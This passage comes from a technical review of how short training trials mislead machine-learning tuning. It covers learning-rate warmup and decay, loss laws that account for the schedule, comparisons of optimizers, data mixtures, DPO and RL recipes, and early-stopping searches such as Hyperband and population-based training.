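g(x) = ∫₀¹ ρ(xu) du.

In a shallow direction, where x is small, a warmup step makes about half as much progress as a step at the peak rate. But in a steep direction where x is just below 2, the limit of stability, the lower rates used during warmup reduce the loss quickly. Each step at the peak rate overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side, so the loss hardly falls.

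Take curvatures of 1 and 0.04 and a peak rate of 1.99. A step at the peak rate removes 2% of the loss in the steep direction and 15% in the shallow one. An average warmup step removes 87% and 8%. After T steps, of which W are warmup, the total loss is approximately

A_s · exp(−g_s W − ρ_s (T − W)) + A_e · exp(−g_e W − ρ_e (T − W)),

where s marks the shallow direction, e the steep one, and A the starting loss in each. A longer warmup raises the first term and lowers the second. In a short run, the first term matters more. In a long run at this peak rate, the shallow loss has largely gone and the steep loss remains, so the longer warmup wins.

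Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives a best warmup that is a straight line in T, with slope

(ρ_s − ρ_e) / (ρ_s − g_s + g_e − ρ_e).

With the numbers above, the slope is 0.07, so the best warmup is about 7% of a long run. The slope changes sign at a peak rate of 2/(h_s + h_e), which is 1.92 here. In the model, long runs need no warmup below that rate, while above it the best warmup grows in proportion to the length of the run. This roughly matches the contrast between the two rows of the table. It also means a short window favours early learning rates that are too high, the reverse of the bias Wu and colleagues found.

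Mini-batch noise can produce the same reversal even when the learning rate is not close to the stability limit. Large early steps move error from steep directions into shallow ones, where it takes a long time to remove. In Topollai and Choromanska's example, a 20-step warmup gives a higher loss than no warmup until step 25, but later its loss is only about a quarter of the loss without warmup.

#### Choosing warmup from shorter runs

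To predict the best warmup for a long run, Topollai and Choromanska extend the two-direction picture to many directions and arrive at a formula for the loss:

L(W, T) = L_∞ + A τ^−p + K τ^−q (W + w₀)^−s, with τ = T − W/2.

The quantity τ is the amount of training, with each warmup step counted as half a step at the peak rate. The second term is the loss that more training removes, and it grows when warmup slows early progress. The third term is the persistent error that warmup reduces. The constant w₀ keeps the formula finite when there is no warmup. When the best W is neither tiny nor a large share of the run, it grows roughly as T^((p+1−q)/(s+1)). The derivation is partly heuristic. The researchers fit the other six constants separately for each model size and peak rate.

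To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose among the tested warmups at 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 128,000 steps. The table gives the mean horizon regret over 33 combinations of model size and peak rate, first with the formula fitted to all the warmup runs and then with it fitted to only three.

| Way of choosing the warmup | Regret, all runs | Regret, three runs |
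|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to loss differences between warmups | 0.00158 | 0.00262 |
| Formula fitted to the losses themselves | 0.00226 | 0.00251 |
| Best share of the run at 32,000 steps | 0.00173 | 0.00847 |
| Best number of steps at 32,000 steps | 0.00300 | 0.00761 |
| Always 10% of the run | 0.01258 | 0.01258 |
| Always 1,000 steps | 0.01379 | 0.01379 |

The formula's regret is 0.00158, compared with roughly 0.013 for the fixed rules. When all the runs are available, most of that gain comes from tuning the warmup at all. Keeping the warmup at the best share of the run gives 0.00173, and the difference is negligible because two or more warmups were often within 0.001 of the best. The formula is more useful when there are only three short runs to learn from, because the simple rules can then only copy one of the three.

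The researchers also trained the 100-million-parameter model, with a smaller batch size, for up to a million steps. These are the losses at two peak rates, with a 1,000-step warmup and with the warmup that the formula predicted from the first 75,000 steps of three runs:

| Peak rate and warmup | 250,000 steps | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005, warmup of 1,000 | 3.370 | 3.337 | 3.311 |
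| 0.005, warmup of 1,000 | 3.371 | 3.347 | 3.322 |
| 0.0005, predicted warmup | 3.371 | 3.336 | 3.312 |
| 0.005, predicted warmup | 3.358 | 3.324 | 3.303 |

With the short warmup, the two peak rates perform equally well at first and then the lower one does better, consistent with Bjorck and colleagues' finding. With the predicted warmup, the higher rate does better throughout, although its advantage shrinks from 0.013 to 0.009. Short warmups may therefore cause part of the decline in the best peak rate, as Topollai and Choromanska suggest. Their runs had no final decay, so they do not show how much of the decline would remain in complete runs with well-tuned warmups.

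### Decay branches

A decay branch is a fair way to evaluate a long training run without ending it. The tuner trains at a stable learning rate, saves a checkpoint, and continues training a copy while lowering the copy's rate to zero. The copy's final loss shows what a complete run of that length would have achieved, and the original continues at the stable rate. To compare two candidates, the tuner branches both at the same step and applies the same decay.

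Liu and colleagues branched off from the main training run of their 8-billion-parameter model and decayed the learning rate over 100,000 steps in each branch. The branches ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores rose quickly once the decay began, so the scores of the undecayed run understated what the model could do. A cosine schedule would not have allowed this comparison between training lengths, because its intermediate checkpoints have undergone different amounts of decay.

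Branches also save computation. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, calculate how many training steps it takes to measure the final loss at 100 evenly spaced run lengths. A stable run with branches that decay over the last 10% of each length takes 11.8% as many steps as 100 separate cosine runs.

Even the branches would be unnecessary if losses measured before decay ranked candidates correctly. Topollai and Choromanska tested this for warmup with the 100-million-parameter model. They tried up to five warmups at each of six peak rates, branched the runs at five points, and decayed the learning rate linearly to zero over 5,000 steps.

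| Branch point (steps) | Pairs of warmups in the same order after decay | Peak rates with the same best warmup | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0001 |

Decay preserved the order of 91% of the pairs, and the best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 cases. In the other eight, the best warmup was longer with decay, so comparisons made without decay slightly favour short warmups. The experiment used a single seed.

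This agreement holds between runs that share a peak rate. It does not justify comparing runs with different peak rates before the decay, because the decay can reverse their ranking, as it did in the noisy quadratic model.

In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that a 20,000-step learning-rate decay was enough to beat a cosine schedule in a 100,000-step run. In 500,000-step runs, longer decays kept improving the results, up to the longest they tried.

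### Predicting the final loss from the whole schedule

Schedule-aware loss laws go further and predict the result of a schedule that nobody has run. Tissue and colleagues propose

L = L₀ + A · S₁^−b − C · S₂.

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, a rough measure of how far training has moved the weights. S₂ measures the benefit of decay. To compute it, one keeps a running total m, which shrinks slightly at each step and grows by however much the learning rate has just fallen:

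m_i = 0.999 · m_(i−1) + (α_(i−1) − α_i).

S₂ is the sum of all the m_i. The benefit of cutting the learning rate therefore builds up over roughly a thousand steps, which reflects a delay the researchers saw in their loss curves.

They fitted the law to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, both with a peak of 0.0002. The result was

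L = 2.628 + 0.429 · S₁^−0.550 − 0.411 · S₂.

This formula predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, with a mean error of about 0.2%.

The fitted law also shows why short trials undervalue decay. For a 20,000-step run, it predicts that holding the rate at 0.0002 and then lowering it linearly to zero over the last tenth gives a loss 0.041 lower than keeping it constant. The decay reduces S₁, which adds 0.006 to the loss, but the S₂ term subtracts 0.047. At 2,000 steps, the reduction in S₁ adds 0.020 and the S₂ term subtracts only 0.008, so the constant rate gives the lower loss, by about 0.013. Tissue and colleagues report a similar reversal, in which their law predicts a lower loss with a constant rate at 10,000 steps but with a cosine schedule at 100,000.

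The law's constants apply to one model, dataset, batch size, warmup and peak rate, so a single fit cannot be used to choose the peak rate or warmup. The law also overstates the benefit of decay when the rate is close to zero, because S₂ and the predicted improvement in loss continue to grow even though the weights have almost stopped moving. It also cannot reliably rank schedules with similar losses. An error of 0.2% is about 0.006 at these losses, nearly as much as the increase in loss from missing the best peak rate by a factor of two, although errors for similar schedules may partly cancel.

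Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, address the earlier law's problem at learning rates near zero. In their law, the benefit of each cut in the learning rate grows with the sum of the rates after it, so it stops growing when the rate reaches zero. They fitted both laws to three runs of at most 24,000 steps and predicted other schedules, including some of 72,000 steps. For models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, their law had mean errors of 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for the earlier law. The schedule with the lowest predicted final loss in their search held a constant rate and then decayed. In a real run of the 400-million-parameter model, it beat both a cosine schedule and tuned versions of the usual stable-then-decay schedule.

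Researchers have also used such terms to check whether decay would change a comparison. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) added a version of S₂ to a scaling law for models that combine images and text. Decay narrowed the gap between combining them early and combining them late in the network, but did not change the conclusion about which to prefer.

Luo and colleagues take the warmup and peak rate as already chosen, possibly through short training runs. The best values of both depend on run length, so a mistake in choosing them carries over into every schedule compared using the law.

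## Comparing optimizers, data and post-training recipes before training ends

Developers also use short trials to choose between whole recipes: which optimizer to use, which text to train on, and how to tune the model afterwards. The noisy quadratic model predicts which way short trials err when choosing learning rates, but no simple model does this for recipes. The evidence comes from experiments that compare early and final rankings of recipes, and how well these agree varies a good deal with the kind of recipe.

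### Optimizers

Many new optimizers for language models are claimed to train up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard version of Adam. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of them against AdamW on models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, and the most promising few at 1.2 billion. They measured run length in multiples of the Chinchilla ratio, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. The main runs covered 1, 2, 4 and 8 times that ratio.

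To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tuned each optimizer separately. In six settings they changed one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. In six more they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or run length, and for the largest model they extrapolated the best values. Much of the new optimizers' claimed advantage disappeared. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline could make it twice as fast, as large a speedup as was claimed for most of the new optimizers.

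Wen and colleagues define speedup by the data that AdamW would need to catch up. For each model size they fit AdamW's final loss after D tokens with

L(D) = aD^−b + L_∞.

If another optimizer reaches some loss with D tokens, solving this equation gives the number of tokens, D′, that AdamW needs to reach the same loss. The optimizer's speedup over AdamW is D′/D.

Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate decayed, so which one had the lower loss depended on when they were compared. Changing the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, could make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. They therefore recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

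The best optimizer can depend on run length even when every run is complete. Muon, an optimizer that preconditions whole matrices of weights, was best at 1 to 4 times the Chinchilla ratio. At 8 times, two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it. At 16 times, Soap beat Muon on both the 130-million and the 300-million-parameter models. Since the model stayed the same size and each optimizer had its own tuned settings, the longer training accounts for the change in ranking. Wen and colleagues suspect that Soap and Kron benefit from keeping a running record of squared gradients, which lets them adapt to differences between directions, but did not test this.

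Model size separately affects the speedup of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW. The speedup reached about 1.4 on the smallest model and fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. Run length cannot explain this decline. Larger models train on more tokens at a given multiple of the Chinchilla ratio, but at a fixed model size, more tokens increased the speedup. A short trial therefore understates the advantage over AdamW and a small model overstates it, so a short trial of a small model can err in either direction. The researchers fitted a scaling law to 16 runs, and it predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio, but they did not train a model that large.

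Batch size can change the ranking too. In the benchmark of 11 optimizers described in the previous section, Semenov and colleagues found that Muon ranked behind two optimizers designed to average out gradient noise. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between this result and their own to batch size, since reducing noise helps more when batches are small. Semenov's group did its most careful tuning with 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's group used at least 400,000.

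### Training data

Comparing training texts takes a lot of compute, because a fair comparison needs a new model for every candidate. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models can stand in for large ones. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Over all pairs of collections, they counted how often the small models' results correctly predicted which collection gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

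Comparisons between models of 150 million parameters identified the right collection in about 80% of pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.6 if there are no ties. This is good accuracy for small runs that used roughly 2% of the compute of the large ones.

Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so smaller models also had shorter runs, and the 80% reflects differences in both size and run length. At equal compute, intermediate checkpoints of larger models predicted the final ranking about as well as smaller models that had finished training. So for choosing data, shortening the run seems to do no more harm than shrinking the model.

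Ranking data collections at one small scale cannot predict when a collection that starts behind will overtake another at a larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends of different collections cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise because accuracy could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. They also tried eight methods that fit a curve to several small models and extend it to the large one. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size, even though extrapolation should help with real crossings.

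How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted it with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until close to the end of the target runs. Accuracy is a coarse measure for a model that gets most questions wrong. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%. Close to the target scale, plain accuracy was usually the better predictor.

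#### The learning rate of the trial

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and used the same rate for every data collection. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this can determine which collection performs best. Developers will tune the final run to whatever data they pick, so in their view collections should be compared by the best model each produces after tuning. In one of their experiments, a 125-million-parameter model did better on a standard web collection than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, but a slight increase in the learning rate reversed that ranking.

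One study tested 23 data recipes on small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 at the small models' usual learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three families of small model at rates below 0.0001. Picking the recipe that looked best at the usual rates could leave the tuned large model with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

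A single training step gives a rough explanation. Let g be the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H the matrix of curvatures of the validation loss. A step with learning rate α changes the validation loss by approximately

−α g_val·g + ½α² gᵀHg.

The first term measures how well the training data's gradients point towards lower validation loss. The second measures the harm from overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. At a moderate rate, a dataset with better-aligned gradients can therefore rank below one whose gradients overshoot less. At a very low rate, the second term almost vanishes and the ranking depends on alignment. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that two datasets rank in the same order on a wide enough model trained at a low enough rate as they would on an infinitely wide one.

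This advice is consistent with the earlier finding that short windows favour learning rates that are too low, because developers use the low rate only to choose the data and then discard it. The experiments varied model size together with training length and used each text only once, so they do not show what happens when a longer run repeats its data.

#### Repeated data

Repetition causes the clearest horizon effect in data selection. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) kept the model size fixed and changed only the length of the run. They mixed a small, clean dataset with a large web crawl and looked for the proportions that gave the lowest loss on text like the clean data.

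For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in a run of 232 million tokens was pure WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles. In a run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85% web text and 15% WikiText. WikiText has only 117 million tokens, so if it were the only training data, each article would appear twice in the short run and 32 times in the long run. After 32 repetitions, the model learns little more from it. With the 15% share, each article appears about five times in the long run.

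The remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the run. If the trial is one sixteenth as long, it should draw on one sixteenth of the clean documents. With T tokens in the run, a clean share h and n tokens of clean data, the number of repetitions is

(T/16 · h) / (n/16) = Th/n,

the same as in the full run. The table gives the distance between the web share that was best in the short run and the share that was best in the full one:

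| Model size | WikiText, ordinary short run | WikiText, matched repetition | PubMed, ordinary short run | PubMed, matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Zhou and colleagues used about as much text from PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, as from WikiText. The smallest model does best with about 24 repetitions of WikiText in the full run. Matching works badly for this model because its reduced dataset then has too few different documents to learn from.

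An alternative is to extrapolate by fitting a straight line to the best number of repetitions at two ordinary short training lengths. This reduced the WikiText error for the largest model from 0.85 to 0.09. Each mixture tested required training equal to 19% of the full run, compared with 6% for a single matched trial.

When the mixture included both clean datasets and the web crawl, one matched trial was no longer enough. Relying on it left a horizon regret of 0.082 for the 757-million-parameter model and 0.095 for the 124-million-parameter model. Adding a second, longer trial removed the regret for the larger model and cut it to about 0.011 for the smaller one. Nearly all these results come from single runs, but when Zhou and colleagues repeated ten of them with three seeds, the loss changed by at most 0.0085.

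### Preference tuning

After pretraining, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples of good answers. This is often followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. DPO's settings include the learning rate and β, which controls the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying close to the starting model.

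Bad hyperparameters can erase the gains from direct preference optimization (DPO). In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the best configuration of a 4-billion-parameter model beat the worst by about 295 points of Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons of answers. DPO gained 176 points over the fine-tuned model it started from, but the worst configurations scored below that model.

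The study covers five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The researchers ranked the configurations after 600 steps, about 30% of training, and again at the end, by average score on eleven benchmarks:

| Model size | Spearman correlation, 30% of training against the end |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 |

An early ranking was therefore informative at every model size, but least informative for the largest model, where a full run takes the most compute. With a second preference dataset and only chat benchmarks, the correlations at the same point ranged from 0.65 to 0.85.

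These numbers probably overstate how well the short run predicts the final result. Each configuration had a single seed, and the early checkpoint comes from the same run as the final model. A run that is ahead at step 600 because of a lucky seed may still be ahead at the end for the same reason, which raises the correlation even though the configuration is no better.

Even so, a partial run on the target model was a better guide than a full run on a model of another size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the configuration that led after 600 steps was also the best at the end. The configuration that won on the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worst on the 4-billion-parameter model among the nine tested on both. The final rankings for the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models had almost no correlation (−0.02) over their nine shared configurations.

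A poor choice of metric could hurt selection more than a short horizon. Validation loss at the end of training had a correlation of only 0.14 with the average benchmark score. A developer who trained every configuration to the end and picked the one with the lowest validation loss would, on average, have chosen one that scored about halfway between the best and the worst.

### Reinforcement learning

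Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The share of problems solved follows a different curve from pretraining loss, because it cannot exceed 1 and often levels off well below that.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this curve with

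R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate on problems held out from training, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute spent, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe with a small C_mid can have the higher pass rate for a long time and still end up below a recipe with a higher A.

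Batch size gives an example. The researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers. The fitted ceiling was 0.610 for the smaller batch and 0.645 for the larger, but C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours for the smaller and 10,909 for the larger. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves give these values:

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
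|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours, or at about 45,000 if the starting pass rate is 0.2 and about 30,000 if it is 0.4. An outer loop that compared the two at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the small batch by a wide margin.

Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens had the same effect. It slowed early progress, with C_mid at 11,272 GPU-hours, but raised the ceiling to 0.645. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues use 0.02 as their margin of error, so both differences in ceiling are larger than the noise.

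Most other choices did not reverse the order. The researchers combined their best settings into one recipe and then reverted them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, and the settings mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A short trial can choose reasonably well among such settings, but it can also miss a later collapse. A recipe modelled on the one DeepSeek published became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit.

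Fitting the curve is meant to replace the early score with an estimate of the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues leave roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises quickly then and is a poor guide to what follows. In their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 50,000 closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, while the saturation curve gave a ceiling of 0.645.

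That success came from a run that had already begun to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only at more compute than most training budgets allow. Before the plateau, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the saturation curve, and both explain more than 99% of the variation on average. A straight line has no ceiling, so data that both fit about equally well cannot show which recipe has the higher ceiling. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but less reliable for programming and planning tasks. Doubling the horizon is useful, but it is far less than the increase from 4,000 to 38,000 GPU-hours in the batch-size example.

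### When the target lies beyond the stage being tuned

So far the target horizon has been the end of the stage in which the choice is made. But pretraining is only the first of several stages, and users care about the model that comes out of the last one. A choice that gives the best model at the end of pretraining can still lead to a worse final model than an alternative would.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Developers want the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning choices that scores best after fine-tuning. They usually pick the pretraining choice, such as a schedule, that scores best after pretraining, and then look for the best fine-tuning choice to go with it. This can miss the best combination when the model that scores best after pretraining is not the best starting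 point for fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this with learning-rate decay, which almost everyone uses because it lowers the pretraining loss. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a constant rate after warmup, and with cosine, linear and stable-then-decay schedules that fell to a tenth of the peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned every model at a wide range of learning rates, so that a poorly chosen fine-tuning rate would not skew the comparison.

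Some models also went through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected high-quality data. The table compares never decaying before fine-tuning with the best result that any decaying schedule achieved on the same measure:

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before (points) | Benchmarks after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
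| 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The models trained without learning rate decay were worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The gains are small, and a gain of 0.3 points would mean little on its own. But the pattern held in all six settings, even though the constant learning rate was compared with the best of several decaying schedules.

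The loss differences before fine-tuning are large by the standards of learning-rate tuning. A gap of 0.127 is more than four times the penalty that Bjorck and colleagues' experiments implied for missing the best peak rate by a factor of four. An outer loop that scores pretraining loss would reject the constant rate, even with longer pretraining trials or more seeds. The decay branches described in the previous section would lead to the same mistake if the comparison stopped when the decay ended.

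The ranking of learning-rate schedules reversed after mid-training and changed again after fine-tuning. Models that kept a constant rate through pretraining and decayed it only during mid-training finished that stage with the lowest loss at both sizes, beating all models that had already decayed it in pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, they scored 0.8 points lower at 1 billion parameters, and 2.5 points lower at 8 billion, than models whose rate had never decayed.

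Yano and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the loss around the final weights. Decay left the 1-billion-parameter model in a region where the average curvature was two to three times as high as without decay. Where the loss curves sharply, the weight changes made in fine-tuning may do more damage to what the model has already learned. Across the seven schedules, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but seven schedules are too few to establish that curvature is the cause.

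The experiments end with supervised fine-tuning, but many released models then go through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether a constant learning rate keeps its advantage through those stages, so even the score after fine-tuning may be a short-horizon measure.

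## Search methods that stop weak runs early

Most automated searches train many candidates briefly, drop the worst, and use the saved compute to train the rest for longer. The final choice is then between runs at or near full length, which removes much of the short-horizon bias, but only among the candidates that survived the early cuts.

### Successive halving

The simplest of these methods is successive halving. The outer loop starts with n candidates and a fixed training budget, which it divides equally among log₂ n rounds. In each round it splits that round's share equally among the runs still going, and then drops the worse half. With eight candidates and a budget of 24 steps, each of the three rounds gets 8 steps:

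| Round | Runs | Extra steps per run | Run length at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Training all eight candidates for 7 steps would take 56.

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied successive halving to hyperparameter search. Its analysis assumes only that the loss of each run approaches some limit. The loss need not fall smoothly, and the rate of convergence need not be known. Under such a weak assumption, no finite trial can prove which candidate is best, because a loss may always start falling again later.

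Suppose two of the candidates have losses of 3.0 + 1/t and 2.5 + 2/t after t steps:

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.500 |
| 2 | 3.500 | 3.500 |
| 3 | 3.333 | 3.167 |
| 4 | 3.250 | 3.000 |
| 8 | 3.125 | 2.750 |

Choosing between them at step 1 discards the better run and, if the target horizon is 8 steps, leaves a horizon regret of 0.375. At step 2 the choice is no better than chance, and from step 3 onwards it is correct. In the eight-candidate search, the second cut, at step 3, would rank these two correctly. But if the first run is fourth after one step and the second run is fifth, the second run is eliminated before then.

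Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough. The order of two runs is certain once each is closer to its limit than half the gap between the two limits. Here the gap is 0.5, and the second run comes within 0.25 of its limit only at step 8. The theorem requires a budget of more than 36 steps for these two runs, although 6 would be enough, because its guarantee must also hold for less favorable curves. Calculating the bound also requires knowledge of the curves, which would make the search largely unnecessary.

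Moving the cut from step 1 to step 3 adds two training steps when there are only two runs. If the search starts with 1,000 candidates and drops 500, those 500 each train for two more steps. That adds 1,000 steps, as many as 125 complete runs of 8 steps. A later first cut therefore requires more compute or fewer candidates.

*Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) tests this problem with 256 synthetic candidates. Each candidate's score rises as μ(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where μ is its final quality and τ sets how slowly the score approaches μ. The scores have no noise, so early rankings are wrong only because candidates learn at different speeds. The paper's method uses prior beliefs about which candidates are promising. With a uniform prior, which favours no candidate, it did no better than standard successive halving.

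### Hyperband

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, deal with the unknown best time for the first cut by trying several. Their algorithm runs successive halving repeatedly, in what they call brackets. Each bracket starts with fewer candidates than the one before and waits longer before its first cut. These are the brackets for runs of up to 81 epochs (passes over the training data) when each cut keeps the best third:

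| Candidates at the start | Cuts after (epochs) | Runs that reach 81 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 1 |
| 27 | 3, 9, 27 | 1 |
| 9 | 9, 27 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 5 |

If t in the earlier example counts epochs, only the first bracket can rank the two runs wrongly, but the second tests a third as many candidates.

The last bracket is ordinary random search, in which every candidate gets a full run. This is why Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, as *DEHB* (2021) notes. However, the last bracket protects few slow starters. A configuration that takes the lead only after epoch 30 is safe from a premature cut only if it is one of the five in that bracket. No bracket trains past 81 epochs, so if the intended run is much longer, they all stop short of the target horizon.

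Early cuts did little harm on the image problems that Li and colleagues tested. They tuned a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on a set of rotated digits with background images. On both, repeating only the most aggressive bracket beat every other method, including full Hyperband, even though that bracket made its first cut after roughly 120 of up to 30,000 steps. Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. On plain MNIST digits, the second bracket in the table, which makes its first cut after three epochs, did best.

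When the learning rate decays, the outer loop must use one of the two kinds of short trial described earlier. If it pauses the runs and later resumes the survivors, the first bracket takes 297 epochs instead of 405, but runs are cut before the decay, which tends to favour low rates. If it restarts the survivors in each round with a complete schedule, the bracket takes the full 405 epochs and the cuts tend to favour peak rates that are too high.

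### Population-based training

Successive halving and Hyperband fix each candidate's settings for the whole run, whereas population-based training (PBT) changes them during training. A population of networks trains in parallel, each with its own settings. At regular intervals, each network in the bottom quarter copies the weights and settings of a network in the top quarter, changes the settings slightly at random, and continues training. The search takes no longer than one training run, and the successive settings used to train the winning network form a schedule.

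The ranking at each interval is a short-horizon comparison. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) used PBT to tune the learning rate of an image classifier on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. Fifty networks trained together and were ranked every 2,400 steps, or about two epochs. As with the greedy tuners described earlier, cutting the learning rate improved performance immediately, so the networks that did it first ranked highest and the others copied them. As a result, the population lowered its learning rate from the start.

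Copying does more damage than an ordinary short trial because it overwrites the losing networks' weights. A later random change can raise the learning rate again, but the higher rate brings back the noise and makes the network likely to lose the next ranking.

#### Judging networks by how fast they improve

Dalibard and Jaderberg's fix, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group is still selected greedily for accuracy. To judge a network in another group, a separate worker copies its weights, trains them with the settings of the best network in the next greedier group, and measures how quickly accuracy rises. A network that has kept a high learning rate may have poor accuracy now but improve quickly once the worker lowers the rate, which would earn it a good score. This resembles the decay branches described earlier. If the worker's copy is improving significantly faster than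 the greedy network, the copy's weights replace the greedy network's.

The method assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better, so it compares the two curves from a point of equal performance. In the example with two runs, the first has a loss of 4.0 at t = 1 and the second reaches 4.0 at t = 1.33. Over the next 0.67 of a step, the first falls to 3.6 and the second to 3.5. The rule therefore picks the better run at t = 2, when a plain ranking shows a tie. It would pick the wrong run if the one improving faster levelled off sooner.

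Dalibard and Jaderberg tested the schedules by training new networks from scratch with them:

| Source of the schedule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| PBT | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 76.5% |
| Made by hand, with the rate scaled by random search | 76.6% |

The repair gained almost five percentage points, enough to match the hand-made schedule but not beat it. Each experiment with 50 networks took about 200 days on one core of a Google TPU, a chip built for training neural networks.

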